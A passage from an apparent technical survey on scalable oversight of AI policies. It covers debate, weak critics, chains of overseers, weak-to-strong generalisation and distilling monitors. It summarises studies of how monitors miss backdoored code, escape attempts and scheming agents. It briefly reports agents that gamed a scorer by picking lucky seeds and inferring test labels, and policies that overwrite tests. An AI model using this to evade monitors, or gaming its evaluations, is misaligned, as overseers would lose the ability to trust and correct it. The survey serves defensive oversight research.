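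Arnesen and colleagues trained a calibrated judge, then trained debaters by having a model argue against itself. The questions came from stories that the judge could not read. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, the stories were 5,000–8,000 words long and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, while training a lone consultant to be persuasive produced no similar gain. The improvement is small, and because the judge could not read the stories, it may simply reflect debaters learning to choose better quotations.

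A further test by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues bears on whether to train the judge. They froze Alice, the judge, and used the true answers to train Bob. Bob learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for doing so directly, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing Alice of the right verdict, perhaps because Alice's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. A developer who has reliable labels should therefore train a strong model to give verdicts directly, if that model can be trusted. Debate is more useful where labels are missing, or where only the weaker model is trustworthy enough to decide.

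### Judges who already believe the policy

A judge who expects the policy to be right may accept its answers without much checking. Suppose the policy is right with probability $a$, and an assisted judge corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers but overturns a share $o$ of its right ones. The judge's accuracy is $a(1-o) + (1-a)c$, which beats simply agreeing with the policy only if

$$\frac{c}{o} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

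To be more accurate than always agreeing with a policy that is right 75% of the time, the judge must be more than three times as likely to correct an error as to overturn a right answer. The required ratio rises as the policy improves, and exceeds 19 when the policy is right more than 95% of the time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment under these conditions, in which 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with the help of GPT-4. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half went straight into a conversation with it, while the other half first read its arguments for both answers. Everyone estimated the probability of each answer before and after the conversation.

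Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. In a second study, people researched the model's longer answers online, some with a research guide the model had written. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they talked with the model for more than one turn. The researchers think many participants may have relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model otherwise. That strategy can raise accuracy even if people can't spot the model's errors, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

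For a monitor, the gain on wrong answers matters more than overall accuracy. This gain supports showing reviewers arguments against an output as well as arguments for it.

The later debate experiment by Carro and colleagues gave a more favourable result for human judges with mistaken beliefs. They chose unfamiliar scientific topics and balanced the groups so that about half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved the judges' accuracy, but only to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. A single consultant left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after.

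The two experiments differ in what the judges knew. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so the judge could not tell which answer the model preferred. The participants in the 2025 study knew they were checking a mostly reliable system. A monitor is usually in the same position as those participants, because it sees the policy's answer before judging it.

In the debate experiment, the effect of reading debates varied between model judges. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. Combining human judges' answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no method of combining model judges produced a significant gain. When similar model judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority, even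 though they had reported more confidence. A developer who uses several weak monitors should probably collect their votes before letting them see one another's reasons.

### Using a weak model only for suggestions

The least demanding role for a weak model is to suggest revisions and leave the judging to others. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The comment could be as general as a reminder to check a boundary case.

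| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Score alone | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

The gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The larger gain on IFEval may come more from the second attempt than from the critique. With 16 attempts at each task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks alone and on 90.8% with the weak critic's comments. When the researchers deliberately chose critiques that had made answers worse, the model still succeeded on 88.0%. But on the science questions, critiques chosen this way removed the whole benefit, so the quality of the critiques clearly mattered there.

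Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training. The strong model learned to write, without seeing a critique, what it would have written with one. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a critique $f$, training minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

which measures how far the model's next-word predictions without the critique differ from its predictions with it. The second term stays fixed during each update. After every pass through the data, the model writes new answers and the weak critic comments on those.

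Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints but fell to 39.3% by the last. The researchers had only 121 held-out science questions and used those same questions to choose the best checkpoint, so the lasting gain on science could be close to zero.

The method also needs known answers or another reliable check, because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct. Its results therefore do not show that weak critiques can replace labels. It is also unclear how much the critic contributed unless the same filter is applied to revisions made without critiques.

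Revision also assumes that the strong model will use the advice well. That is reasonable when a coding model has overlooked a boundary case, but a model that has learned to overwrite its tests has no incentive to act on a comment about them. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the output, and if the weak model is too weak to judge it even with a critic's help, the developer can try an overseer of intermediate ability.

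## Raising overseers in steps

An overseer that fails against a far stronger model may be able to oversee one that is only slightly stronger. A developer could therefore use a small monitor to oversee a somewhat stronger model, then use that model to oversee a stronger one, and so on until the last overseer is close to the policy in ability. Each step involves a smaller gap in ability, but a chain has more places to fail, and an early mistake can affect every later step. Whether the chain is worth building depends on how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens.

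### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the earliest experiment of this kind, in which the overseer and the model it trained improved together. The paper calls the method iterated amplification. The overseer is a person, $H$, helped by several copies of the current model, $X$. $H$ breaks a hard question into subquestions, lets $X$ answer them, and combines the results. The combined system is written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, and $X$ learns to give the same answers directly.

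At first $X$ answers at random, so only the questions that $H$ can answer alone produce useful training data. Once $X$ has learned those, $H$ can rely on it for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to answer those next. $X$ doesn't have to be competent at the start, which avoids one obstacle to early oversight, at least for questions that $H$ knows how to break up.

Four processes run at the same time:

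1. $H$ answers sampled questions with help from $X$, and the program records each subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to predict what $H$ does.
3. $H'$ takes the place of $H$ and answers many more questions, again with help from $X$.
4. $X$ learns to predict those answers.

The stand-in $H'$ saves the person's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so it needs far fewer examples than $X$. But it has to keep training, because the answers it receives change as $X$ improves. To make those answers change more gradually, the researchers used a copy of $X$ with weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches to answer the subquestions.

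They tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a permutation $\sigma$ rearranges 64 items, and $X$ must find where item $x$ ends up after up to 63 applications. The decomposition uses the identity

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big)$$

so $H$ asks where $x$ goes after $k$ applications, then where that item goes after another $k$. The other problems were evaluating chains of variable assignments, adding up a function over inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the label attached to a tree.

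$X$ learned all five, at worst modestly slower than with ordinary training on correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition procedure, plus simple facts such as the value of $\sigma(x)$. This reduction is the main attraction for a developer who is short of labels.

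Errors accumulated slowly. A question at one level depends on several answers from the level below, so the combined system was slightly less accurate than $X$ had been one level down. Suppose $X$ were right about 99% of second powers and its errors were independent. Repeated doubling would then give 98% accuracy on fourth powers and 85% on thirty-second powers, if training corrected no errors. In the experiment, $X$ kept training on the lower levels, where accuracy approached 100%, and moved to larger problems only after it matched at least 85% of its training targets.

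Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm that always split the question correctly. Their results therefore show that the training loop can be stable without an outside reward, but not that people can decompose realistic tasks. For the coding model, "Did this attempt cheat?" might be split into "Which files did it change?", "Do any of them affect the tests?" and "Does the solution pass with the original tests restored?" These questions would catch a familiar hack but could miss a new kind, even if the monitor answered each one accurately.

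### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A developer may have a strong model to serve as the monitor, but only a weak one to label its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned small models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, used them to label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. The larger models could learn to reproduce the small models' mistakes, but the researchers hoped that imperfect labels would be enough to draw out what the larger models had already learned about the task.

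They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the same large model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 50%. Calculating the PGR requires correct labels for a test set, so a developer can't use it on tasks that nobody can label.

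Students almost always did better than their supervisors, though the size of the improvement varied widely. Burns and colleagues then tried bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled data for an intermediate model, which labelled data for a larger one, which supervised the largest model.

| Task | Gap recovered by direct training | Effect of intermediate sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
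| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | None |

Chess was the only task where direct training recovered less of the gap as the student grew, and so the only one where several small steps had an obvious advantage over one big one. The results for the other two tasks are preliminary, but they suggest an inexpensive way to check whether an intermediate model would help. A developer can train two students of different sizes on the same weak labels and compare the share of the gap each recovers. If the larger student does no worse, an intermediate model will probably add little.

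Of these tasks, predicting preferences is the most similar to monitoring, because the student has to judge other outputs, and it had the worst results with either method. Some of the tasks may also have been unusually easy for language models to learn from weak labels, because their pretraining text already contained examples of people doing them well. Pretraining would help a monitor less if it had to detect a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has written about.

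The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes, agreeing with them more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

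The researchers reduced this imitation by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, the term helped little or made results worse. It may therefore be more an alternative to intermediate models than an addition to them.

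### Later tests

Newer studies mostly find that a supervisor works better when it is close to the student in size. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with seven billion parameters gained much more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion. *EnsemW2S* (2025) replicated the original baseline and then combined several weak models to get better labels. GPT-2-large could exceed its supposed ceiling when supervised by GPT-2-medium. In a harder test that moved from easy to difficult questions, better labels from the smallest GPT-2 did not improve GPT-2-xl or larger models, so more accurate supervision evidently can't always make up for a gap in size.

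The gap in ability only partly explains how much a student learns from its supervisor, since the students tested by Goel and colleagues learned more from supervisors unlike themselves. Chains within one model family therefore call for caution, because neighbouring sizes are close in ability but may also make the same mistakes.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested a chain of models in which each student became the next teacher. They trained a small network, the trust function, to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct. The student learned only from the most trusted labels. On chess puzzles, the chain ran from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion.

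| Supervision for the 14B model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels, directly from the 0.6B model | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered labels, through the chain | 39.1% |
| Filtered labels, directly from the 0.6B model | 44.1% |
| Filtered labels, directly from an 8B model | 46.1% |
| Filtered labels, through the chain | 48.2% |
| The same number of correct labels | 40.0% |

The chain added one percentage point without the filter and four with it. The filter alone added six percentage points, so a developer who can use only one of them should choose the filter.

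Surprisingly, filtered labels beat correct ones. This is partly because a puzzle's listed solution isn't always the best move. About 5% of the retained labels differed from the listed solutions, and the chess program Stockfish rated many of those moves higher. But replacing them with the listed solutions only lowered the score from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty gave a score of only 35.9%.

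The filter itself has to be trained on correct labels, which is a serious limitation for monitoring. In the chess chain, the researchers had enough correctly labelled puzzles to train trust functions repeatedly. Trust functions carried over between datasets of the same kind, such as from one set of mathematics problems to a harder one, but performed worse when the form of the task changed. A developer might train one on known hacks and use it to select labels for newer outputs. Since it tends to keep examples that are easy for the teacher, it could discard the unfamiliar hacks that the next monitor needs to be trained on.

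Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe how to set the filter's threshold with a small labelled sample. If a share $\hat r$ of the $n$ retained labels in the sample are wrong, then for a fixed threshold the true share is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 500 retained labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term adds 5.5 percentage points. In the example, keeping this upper limit to at most 10% meant discarding about 84% of the labels. Every step of a chain loses labels this way, so the early models have to label many more outputs than the later ones use.

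The largest improvement over the 2023 results comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was again to predict which reply people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

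The agents could submit unlimited solutions for scoring, and some exploited this by selecting lucky random seeds or working out test labels from changes in the score. But the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data it had not been developed on, so it wasn't only an artefact of the scoring. A different method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, gave no measurable benefit when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly. Until such a method works at that scale, the small-model score is a poor predictor of what a developer would gain.

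*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) raises a theoretical objection to relying on more weak labels. It analyses a model trained on a mixture of its original data and labels from a weak supervisor. Both sources can be biased, and in general no mixture of the two cancels the biases, so collecting more data reduces random error but not systematic error. Burns and colleagues had similarly noted that, with unlimited data, their simplest method would reproduce the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. If a weak monitor never recognises a certain hack, a student trained on more of its labels learns to miss that hack more reliably.

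### The odds that a whole chain holds

In nested oversight, the models being overseen may be actively trying to get past the overseer. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer for the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated each step as a game and gave every model two Elo ratings for it, one as overseer and one as attacker. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an attacker with rating $E_H$ with probability

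$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then related skill at the game to general skill, $g$, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. The relationship has a flat part, a rising part and another flat part:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general skill below $g_1$ can't really play the game, and one above $g_2$ has nothing left to learn, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. In between, each extra point of general skill adds $\alpha$ points at the game. The researchers checked this shape on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, then fitted curves for four games that resemble oversight. They also calculated the chance that every step in a chain succeeds when the starting overseer is 400 general Elo points behind the final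 attacker.

| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general skill improved | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judging, but not debating | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, identify one hidden opponent | Both roles, the overseers' more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both roles, the attacker's more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseeing, with little change in attacking | 9.4% |

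Each figure uses the best number of steps for that game. The figure for debate is much higher than the others but barely above chance, since a judge who guesses wins half of all single debates. Wargames has the lowest figure, even though better models improved as overseers and not as attackers, because the overseer starts too far behind for that trend to help much.

Backdoor code is the closest of the four to monitoring a coding model. The attacker altered a competition program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer on one chosen input. The overseer read the code without its comments and voted five times on whether it was safe. Stronger attackers won more often, but only because they were better at producing working backdoors. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer. If every serious policy can already write working backdoors, the attacker's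 advantage might grow more slowly than the fitted line implies.

The percentages also depend on extending the lines beyond the data. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no game had a gap of 400. In the backdoor games, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The 10% figure is a reason to worry about the trend, but it isn't a measured failure rate.

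### One large step or several small ones

The arithmetic is easier to follow if overseer and attacker gain skill at the same rate. Let the overseer be $g$ points behind in general skill, with a built-in advantage of $b$ points because the game favours its side. It wins a single contest with probability $1/(1+10^{(g-b)/400})$. If the developer splits the gap into $n$ equal steps and all of them must succeed, the probability becomes

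$$P_n = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(g/n - b)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Built-in advantage $b$ | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 600 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

If the overseer has no advantage, even a 100-point step succeeds only 36% of the time, so four successes in a row are very unlikely. With a 600-point advantage, each 100-point step succeeds 95% of the time. Small steps therefore help only when the overseer's advantage is large. Two steps work better than one once the advantage exceeds about 174 points, and four work better than one once it exceeds about 353.

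Extra steps stop helping sooner than one might expect. When $b$ is very large, each step fails with probability close to $10^{(g/n-b)/400}$, and the chain fails about $n$ times as often. Minimising $n \cdot 10^{g/(400n)}$ gives

$$n^* = \frac{g \ln 10}{400}$$

which is 2.3 for a gap of 400, so two steps are best. They cut the chance of failure by at most 37% compared with a single step. Chains are much more valuable across wide gaps. If $g$ and $b$ are both 1,000, one step succeeds half the time and five steps succeed 95% of the time.

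A developer can estimate $b$ by testing the monitor against a policy of equal general ability. An advantage of 400 corresponds to winning 91% of those contests, 600 to 97%, and 1,000 to 99.7%. The last figure would be hard to verify, since 1,000 labelled contests would produce only about three failures.

The formula multiplies the steps' chances of success as if failures were independent, which they may not be. If every overseer in the chain struggles with the same few cases, the failures tend to coincide, and the chance that all the steps succeed can be higher than the product. Inherited errors lower that chance, because an overseer that learned a blind spot from its predecessor will do worse than its rating predicts, and the attacker needs to find that blind spot only once. The formula also assumes that a model that passes its check is a fully trustworthy overseer from then on, although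 winning one game is limited evidence of that.

Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided one shrinks exponentially with repeated use. If a developer builds a new chain for each new policy, and each chain has a 90% chance of success, at least one failure is more likely than not by the seventh chain.

### What overseers inherit

How much of a bias passes down a chain of models depends on how each model learns from the one before. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or contempt for people, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When every generation was trained from the original weights by ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually persisted or faded. With plain documents as training data, it grew substantially in only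 12 of 270 runs, and in those runs the writing usually became less coherent.

When the researchers instead kept the weights from one generation to the next and trained each model to prefer its predecessor's responses over the original model's, traits often grew with every round, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original weights mostly prevented this. Checkability training also resets the verifier to its starting weights each round, a precaution that takes a developer little effort to adopt.

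These experiments don't settle what would happen to a monitor's errors. The models stayed the same size instead of getting stronger, and a trait that shows in every reply is easier to notice than a tendency to miss one kind of hack. Errors would be a problem even if they only persisted. With enough data, one trait lasted for at least 20 generations without growing, and a blind spot that lasted as long would reach the final overseer intact.

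An overseer can pass on its faults even if the next model never reads anything the overseer wrote. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread from teacher to student when the teacher only scored text the student had produced. The teacher scored every token, which conveys far more information than a single flag per output, so an ordinary monitor may transmit less. Still, a developer can't assume that limiting a suspect overseer to grading makes it harmless.

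The stronger model may also become confidently wrong where its weak supervisor was uncertain. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looked for signs of failures in the weak model's blind spots. The variance of the strong model's confidence was the best indicator across the settings tested, although the weak model's uncertainty affected where the failures occurred. Monitoring that variance could help a developer choose outputs for closer review, but it wouldn't show which of the two models was right.

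According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this sort in production. A developer who tries a chain of overseers should test each new one on outputs labelled by the slow, reliable method, including hacks that earlier overseers missed. If the previous overseer labels the outputs instead, the new one will be marked correct whenever both miss the same hack.

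## Distilling a stronger or slower overseer into a monitor

A developer may have an overseer whose judgement is good enough but which is too expensive to run on every output, such as a large model that reasons at length, a panel of models or a group of human experts. Distillation trains a cheaper monitor, the student, to reproduce this teacher's judgements. Suppose the student costs 3% as much per output and needs 10,000 of the teacher's judgements for training. The savings then cover the cost of labelling after about 10,300 outputs, which a policy writing 256 outputs per step produces in roughly 40 steps. If the teacher misses most hacks, the developer should improve it first, because the student will learn to miss them too.

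### What to copy

The developer can copy the teacher's labels, its scores or its written reasoning. If the teacher gives probability $q$ that an output is bad and the student gives $p$, the usual loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. Rounding a hesitant 0.6 up to 1 before training would teach the student to be certain where the teacher wasn't.

Many teachers give scores on a scale, or only say which of two outputs is better. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the teacher's scores for the better and worse output, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ the student's. The student can match the scores, the preference or the margin between the scores:

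$$(r_w-s_w)^2+(r_l-s_l)^2 \qquad -\log\sigma(r_w-r_l) \qquad \big((r_w-r_l)-(s_w-s_l)\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ again squashes a number into a probability. Suppose the student gives 7 and 6 to each of two pairs:

| Loss | Teacher gives 8 and 5 | Teacher gives 8 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching scores | 2 | 2 |
| Matching preferences | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Matching margins | 4 | 0 |

The preference loss treats the two pairs alike, pushing the student's scores further apart in both. The margin loss widens the gap in the first pair but doesn't change the second, even though the student scores both outputs in that pair a point too low. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither loss. This is harmless when policy training compares outputs for the same prompt, but a monitor that flags everything above a single threshold needs scores that are comparable across prompts. A developer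 who trains on pairs should therefore calibrate the trained monitor on individual outputs.

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They distilled GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B into a three-billion-parameter reward model, using 10,000 instructions. The table shows how often each model picked the better of two replies on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%.

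| Model or training | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Student, preferences only | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Student, margins | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| Student, margins and edited pairs | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| Student, all of these and text prediction | 79.5 | 80.2 |

To make an edited pair, the teacher corrects a poor reply with as few changes as possible. The two versions then have nearly the same length and style, so the student has to learn from the change that makes one better. The researchers added these pairs to the original ones, so some of the gain may come from having more data. A developer could make similar pairs for a monitor by having the teacher turn a hack into an honest solution with minimal changes. With text prediction, the student also keeps learning to predict the teacher's replies, much as the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues kept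 predicting text.

The full method kept about 96% of the teachers' accuracy on RewardBench and 90% on RM-Bench, a harder set. Judging by parameter count, the student uses about a fifth as much computation per token as Qwen3-14B. The method also worked with few labels. With 1,000 instructions, the students scored about 76% with either teacher, compared with 50.3% and 64.6% when trained on preferences alone.

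Results on less familiar comparisons were mixed. The students beat their teachers at judging whether replies followed detailed instructions, scoring about 58% against the teachers' 50.8% and 54.2%. On pairs designed to exploit judges' biases, the students scored 57.5% and 63.8%, well below the teachers' 70.0% and 75.0%.

Zhou and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy, and GPT-4o rated the results above those from training on preferences alone. But GPT-4o was also the teacher, so its ratings may have favored the same qualities it had taught the reward models to favor. When five human experts rated a customer-service policy, the difference was much smaller, at 3.5 compared with 3.4 out of 5.

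These experiments provide less support for training a student to copy the teacher's written reasoning. A student that learned to write critiques before scoring reached only 64.2% and 68.1% on RewardBench, below the results of training on preferences alone. Another student did better when it read the teacher's critiques, but this requires the teacher to read every new output, which removes most of the saving. Copying reasoning may be more useful as a starting point for other training. Shan and colleagues' critic, for example, imitated GPT-5 before it trained on real outcomes.

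### Compressing a panel of weak verifiers

The teacher can also be a group of models, none of which is reliable alone. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one. Across four sets of questions, Weaver's choice was correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the most common answer.

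Weaver gives more weight to verifiers that it estimates to be more accurate. It makes these estimates mainly from how often the verifiers agree with one another, and needs correct labels for only about 1% of the data. It then combines the votes using Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{votes})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\prod_i\frac{\Pr(\text{vote}_i\mid\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{vote}_i\mid\text{wrong})}$$

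Suppose half of all answers are correct. Two verifiers that are right 80% of the time accept an answer, and one that is right 60% of the time rejects it. If the verifiers err independently, the odds that the answer is correct are $4\times4\times\tfrac{2}{3}$, or a 91% chance. If the two better verifiers always vote alike, the second vote adds no information and the true chance is 73%. A student trained on the 91% figure would then learn the panel's overconfidence. This is a realistic concern because Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors among frontier judges.

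Saad-Falcon and colleagues distilled Weaver's probabilities into a student model with 400 million parameters that reads a question and an answer together. The student kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance (the paper also gives 98.7%) and cut the computation for verification by 99.97%. Total computation per question fell by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs. The total reduction is smaller apparently because it includes the computation for writing the answers, which the student can't reduce. They trained the student on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on new kinds of question or answers from a different policy.

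### Fixed and synthetic examples

A fixed set of outputs takes the least work to label, because the teacher reads each output once and the developer can reuse the labels for every candidate monitor. The outputs can come from models other than the policy. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) had frontier models write 2,000 records of agents at work. In half of them, the agent was scheming, meaning it secretly pursued its own goal while appearing to cooperate.

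The researchers mostly used these records to choose and refine prompts for frontier models, and did not train the monitors' weights. They tested the monitors on 7,500 records of agents running real code in five environments, where automatic checks showed whether a hidden task had succeeded. They measured recall averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%, a measure on which random guessing would score 0.1. The monitors chosen on the two synthetic sets scored 0.853 and 0.866. A monitor chosen using 1,000 records from the test environments scored 0.81, so the synthetic examples were at least as useful in that comparison.

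More optimisation rarely helped and often led to overfitting. In one pilot, fine-tuning the open model Kimi K2.6 on all 2,000 records did no better than choosing the best of 15 prompts. The pilot used a single set of adapter settings, so it doesn't rule out gains from better training. With this method, the developer doesn't need to collect real examples of scheming, but running the monitor still costs as much as running a frontier model.

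The test agents also schemed because the researchers had told them to. The test set left out the 49% of assigned hidden tasks that failed, so the scores don't cover unsuccessful attempts, which a monitor should catch too.

When Storf and colleagues filtered the examples, they gave the filter a description of the deception the agent had planned, so that it only had to confirm that the record contained it. A filter that sees only what the monitor sees will discard the scheming it fails to recognise, and the remaining data won't reveal that weakness. A developer can similarly give a teacher hidden test results or the end of an episode, but the student may then have to learn judgements that its own input can't support.

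### Distilled offline or trained with the policy

A fixed set becomes riskier when the student's scores train the policy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, compared guidance distilled offline with guidance that develops alongside the policy. Their agents work in text environments, including a simulated household and an online shop. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress and labels it positive, neutral or negative. It reads this guidance when choosing the action, and later in training the label also earns a reward $g_t$ of 0.1, 0 or −0.1. The reward for a whole episode is

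$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t g_t$$

The weight $\lambda$ is zero for the first 40 training steps, rises to one by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to zero by step 80. One model writes both the guidance and the actions, so each update trains both. For Qwen3-1.7B, the success rates were:

| Training | Household | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 72.7% | 32.0% |
| With guidance | 81.3% | 49.2% |
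| With guidance that also earns reward | 89.8% | 56.3% |

Applying the full guidance reward from the first step gave only 39.7% in the shop, so the delay mattered.

For the offline version, a copy of Qwen3-1.7B learned to rate steps in the household environment, seeing each episode only up to the step it was rating. Its teacher, Qwen3-32B, saw the whole episode, including the outcome, and graded each rating from −1 to 1. The student's ratings improved during distillation. But when the researchers used the student to reward a policy, training became unstable, and when the student only gave guidance, the gains didn't last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed episodes the student learned from and the changing episodes the policy produced.

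Their explanation is plausible and fits how policies exploited frozen overseers in other experiments, but this comparison doesn't isolate it. The online guidance learned from success at the task and shared its weights with the policy, whereas the offline student learned to get good grades from a teacher that had access to each episode's outcome. Any of these differences could have affected the result. A cleaner experiment would have Qwen3-32B grade ratings of the current policy's episodes and change nothing else. If training then became stable, the mismatch would be the likely cause. Freezing a copy of the online guidance partway through training would separately test whether any guidance fails once it stops learning.

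Another experiment in the paper gives a reason to doubt that the mismatch is the full explanation. In the shop, the researchers kept the policy from step 40 and replaced only its guidance. The policy succeeded 18% of the time with guidance from step 10, 25% with guidance from step 40 and 27% with guidance from step 80. If a close match to the policy mattered most, the guidance from step 40 should have worked best. Training seems to have improved the guidance in general. However, the guidance model at step 80 had also learned from earlier policies' episodes, and this experiment used the guidance only to choose actions, not as a reward.

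The online method is also a poor model for a monitor because the policy is rewarded according to its own ratings. A household episode can last 50 steps, so with $\lambda=1$, rating every step positively could earn up to 5 points, while completing the task earns 1 if success carries the usual reward. The schedule limits this incentive by removing the guidance reward before training ends, so the policy is then trained on the true task reward. A developer who needs a monitor because the task reward is unreliable doesn't have that protection. It would be safer to keep the monitor separate from the policy and have the teacher label the policy's latest outputs.

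### Production probes for Gemini

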